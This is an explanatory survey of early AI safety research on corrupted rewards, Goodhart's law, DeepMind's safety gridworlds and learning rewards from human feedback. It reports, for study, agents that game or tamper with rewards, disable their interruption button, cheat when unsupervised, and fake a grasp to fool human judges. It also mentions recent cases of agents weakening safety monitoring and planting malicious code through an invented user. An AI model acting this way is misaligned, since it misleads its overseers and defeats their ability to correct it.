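These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and defined four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the measure increases |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
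| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The case where a measure of 4 predicts a goal of 2 is benign, because the expected goal keeps growing at half the rate of the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, the result is benign even if they depend on each other, provided the goal varies more than the error.

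They also constructed a strong case, in which options with low goal values are the most likely to have huge errors. As selection increases, the expected goal value falls toward zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, though still heavy. To predict the damage, a designer would therefore need to know both how heavy the tail is and how the errors depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in practice people can observe neither.

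## DeepMind's test environments and division of AI safety, 2017 and 2018

Goodhart's law is about people who choose among options by a faulty measure. A learning agent has a further difficulty, because it learns the reward in each situation only by going there, and the reward it observes may be false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalized this problem. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the highest possible reward.

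Every state s in their model has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. It sees only an observed reward,

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

The *corruption function* Cₛ can replace the true reward with any other, and it may differ from state to state. In most of the house it changes nothing, but in the shower it turns every reward into 1. An agent can average out ordinary noise by returning to the same place many times, but this doesn't help in the shower, where the observed reward is 1 on every visit. The same notation can describe OpenAI's racing boat, whose score was too high in the lagoon, and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. Everitt and colleagues judged agents by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start.

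Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.2 per step in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. Both readings may be correct, or the corruption function may have flipped every reward, so that the shower is really worth 0 and the kitchen 0.8. The robot observes the same numbers in both cases. Over 100 steps, staying in the shower earns 100 if the readings are correct and 0 if they are flipped, while staying in the kitchen earns 20 or 80. Whatever the robot does, its totals for the two cases add up to 100. If it stays in the wrong room, it earns 80 less than it could have. If it splits its time evenly, it earns 40 less than it could have in either case, and no other plan has a better worst case.

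Everitt and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret there could be. (Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar flip to show that behavior fits opposite preferences.)

They didn't find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed reward and true reward. So they made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states could be corrupt, that the agent could go anywhere and stay there, and that many states had high true reward. They then considered an agent that maximizes observed reward, and a more sophisticated one that treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward, much as the Berkeley researchers recommended. Both could still do almost as badly as possible, losing 99 percent of the available reward in the long run when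 100 states might be corrupt.

The more sophisticated agent also fails. After exploring, it goes to the state whose observed reward seems the best evidence of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, the agent never finds out, because it learns about a state's reward only while it is there. Treating observed rewards as evidence therefore helps only if the agent has something to check them against.

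### Asking in the kitchen, or choosing at random

One remedy is to let the agent learn about the shower while it is somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues called this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. If at most q places are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it hears about from more than 2q places. With one corrupt place, three reports are enough, because at least two of them will be correct and agree. A single report is enough if it comes from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory.

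Careful human evaluations can meet this condition. So can stories, because they can describe any situation and be told almost anywhere. Watching a person works less well, because the robot mostly learns about states it could reach within a few steps. Everitt and colleagues thought agents with several sources of evidence would probably be safest. People also learn their values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents.

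The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. If everyone in the house has the same mistaken belief about the shower, all three reports will be wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that irrational supervisors and biased evaluations probably need different assumptions.

The other remedy needs no extra information. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there. This is a form of quantilizer, like the one Jessica Taylor proposed for limiting optimization. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one is corrupt, and at least 32 have an observed reward of 0.968 or more. The chance of picking the corrupt state is then at most 1 in 32, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94. With n states and the best threshold, the long-run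 regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

Choosing at random helps because a maximizer seeks out exactly the states whose rewards are too high. It wouldn't help if the corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues guessed that in the boat race, an agent that accepted a score about 20 percent lower could choose at random from many ways of winning.

The test used a grid of 25 tiles. The goal tiles were worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.009. A quantilizer with a threshold of 0.8 had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. With only one goal tile, its true reward was 0.05. An even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile should have averaged about 0.45, so the program apparently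 didn't behave quite as the theory prescribes.

Later experiments support the general case for restraint in optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowers true performance. But the 2017 quantilizer has to visit every state before it chooses, which no robot in a real house could do. Everitt and colleagues described a more general version that doesn't need to stay in one place, but said that version was unsuitable for practical use.

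### Eight problems on a small grid

Four of the five authors then joined a larger group that built a set of test worlds. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) complained in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that AI safety had no equivalent of the standard data sets that had sped up other research. Their worlds are grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In several of them, reaching a goal earns 50 points and every step loses 1.

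Each world has a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a *performance function* R*, which it doesn't. R* scores how well the agent does what the designers want, including safety. If R and R* differ, the world poses a *specification problem*. If they are the same, it poses a *robustness problem*: the agent has the right objective, but something else makes it hard to achieve.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each world. Rainbow is an improved version of the DeepMind program that learned Atari games. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using its own recent behavior.

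| Problem | Type | What the world contains | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Specification | A tile that stops the agent half the time, and a button that disables it | A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow ignored the interruptions |
| Side effects | Specification | A box that the agent can push into a place it can't be moved from | Both ignored whether the move was reversible |
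| Absent supervisor | Specification | A shortcut that costs 30 points, but only under supervision | Both took the shortcut when unsupervised |
| Reward gaming | Specification | A boat race and a tomato garden with loopholes | Both used the loopholes |
| Self-modification | Robustness | Whisky that makes the agent move mostly at random | Rainbow drank it (the test doesn't suit A2C) |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | A bridge over lava that moves by one cell after training | Both did very badly after the move |
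| Adversaries | Robustness | Two boxes, with a reward placed by a friend, a foe or chance | A2C did almost perfectly, and Rainbow ended up doing badly against the foe |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | An island surrounded by water that breaks the robot | Both learned the route, but entered the water more than 100 times |

In the tomato garden, the agent waters a plant by walking onto it, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. With a dozen plants, one would dry out about every three steps, so the agent has to keep moving. R counts the plants that *look* watered, and R* counts the plants that are actually watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that puts it over its head sees every plant as watered. Both agents learned to stay in that cell, collecting the maximum reward while the plants dried out.

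Leike and colleagues raised the objection that this test is unfair, because the agent can't learn from its rewards that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler. The house robot can't learn the truth about its shower for the same reason. They said the failures were to be expected, since neither algorithm has a way to handle a wrong reward. We therefore learn little about A2C or Rainbow from the specification results beyond what the design of the tests already guaranteed. The worlds are more useful for testing new methods, such as agents that ask people about hypothetical situations. These methods have to work without help from R*, which Leike and colleagues wrote by hand for each world.

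The whisky world shows how an agent can fail even when its reward is correct. A gold coin is worth 50 points, a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5, and each step subtracts 1. After drinking the whisky, the agent moves at random 90 percent of the time. If the coin is eight steps away, an agent that goes straight to it without drinking earns 50 − 8 = 42 points, while one that drinks and takes 50 steps to reach it earns 5 + 50 − 50 = 5.

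Rainbow drank the whisky anyway, because it normally estimates the value of each action as if it will act perfectly afterward. By that estimate, drinking leads to 5 + 50 − 8 = 47 points and is the better choice. When Leike and colleagues switched Rainbow to a rule called Sarsa, which accounts for how the agent will actually behave, it learned to walk around the flask.

The lava world is closer to what people worry about in real deployment. The agents learned to cross a bridge in one place, then were tested with the bridge moved up or down by one cell. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

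Rainbow's good result on interruptions depended on a programming detail. It was indifferent to them only because the researchers had changed it to learn from the action an interruption forced on it instead of the action it had chosen.

Leike and colleagues saw a reason for safety research to put specification first. An agent that becomes more robust will usually earn more reward, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the reward. The argument seems right, but an incentive to improve helps only if the agent gets the chance to learn, and the agents in the lava world had no training on the moved bridge.

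### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team extended this division in *Building safe artificial intelligence*, the first post on a new research blog. In *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), wrote that the team planned for later posts to fit broadly within the same framework.

The post distinguishes three descriptions of what a system is for. The *ideal specification* is a perfect description of the designer's wishes. The *design specification* is the objective the designer gives the system, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is the objective you would infer from the system's behavior. For the racing boat, these are roughly "finish the race", "hit targets" and "circle in the lagoon".

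*Design problems* come from a gap between the ideal and design specifications. Side effects are design problems because the designer's objective leaves out the vase. *Emergent problems* come from a gap between the design and revealed specifications. The post's examples include wireheading, delusions (in which an agent manipulates its own observations) and creating dangerous sub-agents.

*Robustness* means that a system stays within safe limits when something disturbs it, such as unfamiliar conditions or an input designed by an adversary to fool it. The system can prevent trouble by exploring safely and generalizing cautiously, or it can recover from trouble. For example, a cleaning robot that meets its first cat might prevent harm by keeping its distance until it knows more. If it has already started spraying the cat, recovery requires at least that it stop.

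The 2018 post added *assurance* to the gridworlds scheme. Assurance covers *monitoring*, which includes methods for interpreting what a system is doing, and *enforcement*, which includes the ability to interrupt it. The gridworlds paper had treated interruption as a specification problem, but the 2018 post moved it to assurance.

Richard Ngo, then a young AI safety researcher, thought this division was an improvement because it separates the properties people want a system to have from the tools that limit the damage if it lacks them. He worried that the division did not cover whether a method will still work on systems smarter than people. Rohin Shah replied, reasonably, that this is a requirement for solutions, while the post was sorting problems.

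### Where a learned goal would go

The robot vacuum described earlier trained where dust settled only on a brown rug. It might have learned to plan its routes around cleaning rugs, even though its reward was correct. If it then ignores the dust in a new flat, is that a problem of specification or of robustness?

Under the gridworlds rule, the robot's failure is a robustness problem because the reward and the performance function are the same. Under the 2018 definitions, it could be an emergent specification problem, because the robot's behavior reveals a different objective from the one its designer wrote. It could also be a robustness problem, because the failure begins when the robot enters unfamiliar surroundings. The scheme could therefore cover goals that a system acquires in training. It had no separate name for them, though the idea of dangerous sub-agents came fairly close.

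People noticed the ambiguity at the time. Ngo wanted to treat the problem of keeping a system's goals the same in new conditions as one of specification, partly because making a system more capable itself changes the conditions. Shah thought it could fit either category and wanted a more precise account of the difference.

The choice matters because Leike and colleagues thought robustness problems were less urgent, since the agent gains by solving them. A robot that wants clean rugs does nothing for that goal by learning to want clean floors. More training in the new flat might change its goal, but the robot has no reason to seek that training. A learned goal therefore counts as a robustness problem under their rule, even though the agent doesn't gain by solving it.

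DeepMind's own use of the word "specification" didn't make this division clearer. DeepMind (2019) described its work on robustness as checking whether systems meet a list of specifications, and defined a bug as any behavior inconsistent with them. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who led that work, said that training examples are only ever a partial specification. On that view, the robot did everything its training specified, but the specification was incomplete.

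DeepMind researchers later took the opposite view. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described systems that competently pursue the wrong goal even though the specification is correct, and called this "a specific form of robustness failure".

### Matching the gaps to Goodhart's law

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (August 2019), Krakovna and Kumar tried to connect DeepMind's scheme to the four Goodhart types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial). This required adding levels to the scheme. A *model specification* is the best objective that a chosen formalism can express, such as the best reward function over a given set of states. An *implementation specification* is the program that runs, including any bugs.

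| Gap between specifications | What goes wrong there | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal and model | The formalism can't express everything people want | Regressional |
| Model and design | The designer writes a poorer objective than the formalism allows, which leads to gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design and implementation | Flaws in the program let the agent tamper with its reward | Causal |
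| Implementation and revealed | The agent fails to do what the program rewards, for example by exploring unsafely | None |

The extra levels help classify the agent's behavior in the tomato garden. If the design specification is "reward plants that look watered", the agent under the bucket followed it exactly, but if it is "reward watered plants", the agent exploited how the program measures watering. Krakovna and Kumar treated changes to an agent's observations as tampering, which places the bucket problem in the gap between the design specification and its implementation.

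They called both gaming and side effects extremal, for different reasons. In the boat race, following the course scores well, but a strong optimizer finds that circling in the lagoon scores higher. In the vase example, delivering the box safely earns the maximum reward, but so does breaking the vase on the way, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Most of the highest-scoring outcomes are therefore bad.

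The mapping also suggests different remedies. Designers can deal with a poor proxy by having the agent take it less literally, as quantilizers and inverse reward design do. For tampering, they have to remove the agent's incentive to affect its reward in ways that bypass the real goal.

Krakovna and Kumar weren't sure that their model level separates regressional from extremal failure, since a badly chosen formalism can also mislead a system systematically. Adversarial failure didn't fit in any single place, because an adversary can exploit any gap between the ideal and the program. In an update, they put learned optimizers in the last row, since training can produce an optimizer with the wrong goal even when the program matches people's wishes exactly.

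Evan Hubinger proposed that outer alignment matched the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and that inner alignment was part of the gap between the design and revealed specifications. Krakovna disagreed about outer alignment. She would still call tampering an outer alignment problem, even though it comes after the design, because it exploits a flaw in how people implemented the objective. She had hoped that others would suggest different mappings, but few did, and she later concluded that connecting different ways of dividing up the field was less valuable than she had thought.

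### Later uses, and DeepMind's 2025 account

The three-part scheme had more success on its own. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the major machine-learning conference ICLR, organized its subject around the scheme, adding fairness to specification and privacy to assurance. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, used the three categories to introduce AI safety to policymakers. Its definition of assurance, ensuring that human operators can easily analyze and understand a system, left out the enforcement half of the 2018 category. Rudner and Toner then wrote separate briefs on robustness, assurance and specification in the same series.

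CSET's definitions don't settle the question about the vacuum either. Specification concerns whether a system's behavior matches its designer's intentions, and robustness concerns whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. The robot that scrubs the clean rug has a specification failure, and if the neglected floor is dangerous, it has a robustness failure too.

By April 2025, DeepMind was dividing the subject differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, considered only harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and grouped them by the kind of defense they need:

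- *misuse*, in which a user tells the system to do harm
- *misalignment*, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend
- *mistakes*, in which the system causes harm without realizing it
- *structural risks*, which arise from many people, organizations or systems interacting, with no single one at fault

They concentrated on misuse and misalignment. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should handle most mistakes, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

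The older categories remain in this account as parts of the defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model by getting accurate judgments of its behavior (much of the old specification problem) and working out which situations it must train on to behave well elsewhere (robustness). In case that fails, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access, which is close to what the 2018 post called assurance. Shah and colleagues also warned against casually using a monitor's output as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

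This division no longer depends on whether the reward was wrong. An agent that exploits a bad reward and an agent that learned a bad goal from a good reward are both misaligned if they know the developer wouldn't want the result. Shah and colleagues used "know" very broadly, to include a bias the model has absorbed as a kind of instinct.

That makes the new categories harder to apply to a particular case. Leike and colleagues could classify the tomato garden by comparing two functions they had written. Classifying it by the 2025 definitions would require finding out whether the agent under the bucket knows that the plants are dry. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in October 2026, when it couldn't determine why its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

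## Learning the reward from human feedback, 2017 and 2018

DeepMind's researchers could write a second function for the tomato garden that scored what they really wanted. Nobody knows how to write such a function for scrambling an egg, because it would have to work from a robot's sensor readings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on the rewards the network predicted.

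The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted a method for tasks that people can recognize as done correctly but can't demonstrate, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. People couldn't give every reward, because a deep reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience. DeepMind (2017) presented the method as a way to avoid specifying a goal in advance, because getting the goal even slightly wrong could be dangerous.

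### Fitting a reward to people's choices

While the agent acts, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The program meanwhile picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The *reward model*, the network that predicts rewards, is continually adjusted to fit all the choices so far.

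The reward model never sees a correct reward, so the researchers needed a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let R̂₁ be the total reward that the model predicts over the first clip, and R̂₂ the total over the second. The predicted probability that a person chooses the first clip is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂₂ − R̂₁)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50 percent if they are equal and 88 percent if the first clip is 2 points ahead. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, because the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

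Training minimizes the *cross-entropy*, which for each pair is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a gap of 2 points, this is 0.13 if she picks the clip the model favored and 2.13 if she picks the other. A surprising choice therefore changes the model much more than an expected one. The change raises the predicted reward for what happened in the clip she picked and lowers it for the other clip.

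People also make mistakes. If a contractor mistakenly picks a clip that is 10 points behind the other, the formula gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the model would have to change drastically to fit it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that no choice has a probability below 5 percent.

The researchers also removed other hints about the task. In the standard versions of these environments, an episode may end when the robot falls over, which can teach the agent that falling matters. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

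### Backflips and a fake grasp

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks whose real rewards the researchers knew but hid from the agents. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. The researchers then tried seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons each. The agents learned a good deal in most of the games but often fell short of agents trained on the score.

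The method took little human time or money. People needed three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

The experiments also used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward, to see how much human error mattered. Human feedback was usually slightly less effective than the simulated judge's. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car. People rewarded any progress toward passing, and the agent that learned from them did better than one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. In Q*bert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, perhaps because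 short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The more interesting tests used tasks that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. The researchers judged the clips in these tests, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have taught the backflip as easily.

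When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the human comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the real reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it played endless volleys. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

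More feedback through the same camera would not have helped, because the reward model correctly predicted people's choices and the people were wrong. In the terms Christiano had used for informed oversight, the overseer's score B(y) was high and the real value U(y) was low. Training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp from one angle, so the robot could fool its judges without being cleverer than they were or intending to fool them.

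### Nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that people convey only a few hundred bits per hour by choosing between clips. They also pointed out that if an agent never reaches the interesting parts of a game, people get no clips worth comparing. They therefore had an expert demonstrate each game several times, trained the agent to imitate the expert, and then improved its play by training it on the reward model. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons automatically by marking a clip of the expert as better than a clip of the agent from when it had only learned to imitate.

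In most of the experiments, the judge was again a program that chose the clip with more game points. The table gives average scores for the expert and for two groups of agents that learned from demonstrations. One group also learned from 6,800 comparisons plus the automatic ones, and the other from the real game score.

| Game | Expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with real score |
|---|---|---|---|
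| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than the real score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other games, though it was at a disadvantage because it was based on feedback about less than 1 percent of the agent's steps. Ibarz and colleagues counted the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a lot before it earns any reward. Agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress in either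 game.

The agent did very poorly in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air, because it never learned to surface. As in 2017, the researchers had replaced the end of the game with a penalty, but the penalty was small, and an agent that stayed down had more time to shoot enemies. Comparisons also carry little information about how much better one clip is than another. A judge who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 points to 10, so the reward model gave too little reward for bringing rescued divers to the surface.

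Ibarz and colleagues also tested human judges, who mislabeled 5 to 10 percent of the pairs. They did better than the program only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they tried to help. In Pong and Breakout, they favored clips where the agent hit the ball. The agent could then sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because the game would restart with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. OpenAI's racing boat had gone wrong in much the same way, by collecting rewards for intermediate steps, but in these games people had taught the rewards by example instead of writing them down.

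### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues next took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This didn't work significantly better in any game, even though the model had finished learning before the agent began. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes in the model, and its predicted reward rose while its real score fell sharply.

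Hero is the most worrying of the three because its reward model had looked accurate. Its predicted rewards agreed well with the real ones over stretches of 1,000 steps, but the researchers checked this on the play of an agent that had already trained successfully, and the new agent sought reward through different behavior. Ibarz and colleagues suggested that the models were imprecise about when rewards occur, which an agent can exploit even if the totals over long stretches are about right. So a reward model can pass a sensible test on ordinary behavior and still fail once an agent optimizes it. OpenAI's overoptimization experiments of 2022, which also used fixed reward models, measured this effect in language models.

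When feedback continued throughout training, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, the judge marked it as bad, and the model changed. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

That conclusion gives people slightly too much credit. In these runs, the judge was a program that read the game score, so a misleading camera angle could not fool it. The experiment shows that continued feedback repairs errors in the reward model when the judge is right. The grasping robot exploited an error by its human judges, so continued feedback would have kept rewarding it. Repair also comes only after the agent has misbehaved often enough for someone to notice, which is less acceptable in a hospital than in the game Hero.

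### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In November 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling as a general approach to aligning AI systems. They divided the problem into learning *what* to achieve, from the user's feedback, and learning *how* to achieve it, by reinforcement learning. The user judges outcomes, and the agent works out which of its actions led to them. The agent can therefore become better at the task than its user, since someone who has never done a backflip can still see whether a robot landed one.

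The division also makes failures easier to trace. If an agent does badly, the reward model may have failed to fit people's choices, or the agent may have failed to maximize the predicted reward. People may also have clicked on the wrong clip or wanted something other than what the researchers measured. Ibarz and colleagues could partly separate these causes by inspecting the reward model on its own.

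One of the proposal's two stated assumptions is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". The supporting argument was that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks can learn fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog, from enough labeled examples.

The other assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. For instance, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take extremely long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have this property, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Leike and colleagues noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because stating an answer is no harder than judging one, but thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation.

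The analogy with round trips gives the proposal only limited support, because it covers problems that have an exact and fast check. The proposal was for tasks such as running a business, where the user may not know for years whether a decision was good. The paper itself lists outcomes that people can't easily evaluate, including machine code, folded proteins and the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem.

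Leike and colleagues expected that if both assumptions held, reward modeling would solve all design specification problems. A correct reward function would give the agent no reason to cause side effects, resist being switched off or cheat when unsupervised.

They justified this ambition with a short existence argument. A *history* is the sequence of an agent's actions and observations. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants and avoids all of these problems. Define a reward function that gives the agent a positive reward every few steps if its history is in H, and zero otherwise. As long as good behavior is possible, an agent that earns the maximum reward will stay in H. Therefore at least one reward function produces exactly the behavior the user wants.

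This is correct, but it assumes the hard part of writing that reward function, which is knowing, for every possible history, whether the user would accept it. The argument also applies equally to hand-written rewards, so it gives no reason to learn a reward instead. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that in practice the reward model might be too small to represent such a function, learning it might require too much data, the model might generalize badly, and the agent might not learn the behavior the model rewards.

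They also limited the problem to one agent and one user, leaving aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. They thought the Berkeley researchers' cooperative game had mostly moved the difficulty of specifying a reward, because the designer has to specify a range of likely rewards instead of one. The game also assumes that the person knows her own reward function, in which case she could give it to the robot.

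### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling* for outcomes that people can't judge unaided. The user first trains a simple agent A₁ by ordinary reward modeling. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent A₂, which helps the user judge A₃, and so on. They described this as a form of iterated amplification.

Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a novel for every attempt would take too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistants directly. The user then scores the novel with their help.

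The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot was copied, the agent is free to copy one. Leike and colleagues hoped agents could help with this too, with one proposing how to divide up the evaluation and another looking for anything the first had missed.

They left open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. Suppose each round of training adds an error of 1 unit, and some multiple c of the previous agent's error carries over:

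eₖ = c · eₖ₋₁ + 1.

As an illustration, if c is 0.5, the error never exceeds 2 units, however many rounds there are, but if c is 1.5, it exceeds 100 units by the tenth round. Leike and colleagues thought that if someone could bound the error, they could argue by induction that the whole chain is aligned, with each step relying on the one before. They suggested having groups of agents check one another to reduce mistakes, but had no experimental estimate of c.

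### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues expected five main difficulties, any of which could stop the method from scaling up.

*Amount of feedback* is the most ordinary of these. With unlimited data, a large enough model could store the right reward for every situation, so the question is how much it can learn from the feedback a realistic budget allows. Existing records of human behavior might help. They estimated that annotating every longer film in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million.

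*Feedback distribution* is the problem that people have mostly judged what the agent already does. The reward model also needs to be accurate in situations the agent hasn't visited, so that the agent seeks out the good ones and avoids the bad ones.

*Reward hacking* includes both gaming the reward model and tampering with it or with the feedback that trains it.

*Unacceptable outcomes* are mistakes that an agent must not make even once, such as cooking with poisonous ingredients. Comparing clips can't prevent the first such mistake, because people see the clips only after the agent has acted. Leike and colleagues suggested asking people about hypothetical situations and training a separate model to block dangerous actions. Blocking may work better than a large penalty, because an agent might accept the penalty for a larger reward later.

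The *reward-result gap* is the difference between the reward an agent trains on and the one it seems to be optimizing, and it remains even if the reward model is perfect. Enduro is a fairly clear example. The learning algorithm used in 2017 scored 0 with about 3,300 comparisons, while the one that Ibarz and colleagues used scored 1,400 with about 3,400 comparisons and no demonstrations. Such similar amounts of feedback suggest that most of the difference came from how the agents explored and learned.

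This gap is hard to measure because doing so requires inferring a reward from behavior. Any behavior fits many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, and Leike and colleagues accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the general problem is impossible to solve. A researcher can see that an agent scores badly in Enduro but may not be able to tell what, if anything, it is pursuing instead.

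Leike and colleagues singled out reward hacking from the five challenges. Better reward models can solve it in principle, but the team called the question of whether they can do so in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They reprinted the graph of the frozen reward model to show the danger. They also cautioned that success was not guaranteed and that readers should not take the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. The paper's purpose was to identify the research that would show whether reward modeling can scale.

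### The two assumptions in language models

Developers later applied the 2017 method to language models, having people compare written answers instead of clips. The technique became known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 proposal, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that about 50,000 comparisons were enough to make models the size of GPT-3 considerably more aligned.

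The assumption that intentions are learnable has held up well for ordinary requests. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported that the company's models had become much better aligned between May and November 2025, and that simple changes to the training data were very effective. Anthropic measured this by having an AI agent try to provoke each model into misbehaving and another model judge the results. Leike called the measurement very imperfect, and Anthropic was testing its own products. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also found that more capable models were more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

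However, a system can learn what people intend without acting on it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that in November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They objected that training rewards a high score rather than a wish to help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano cited a safety test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project and then invented another user to persuade its maintainer to accept the code.

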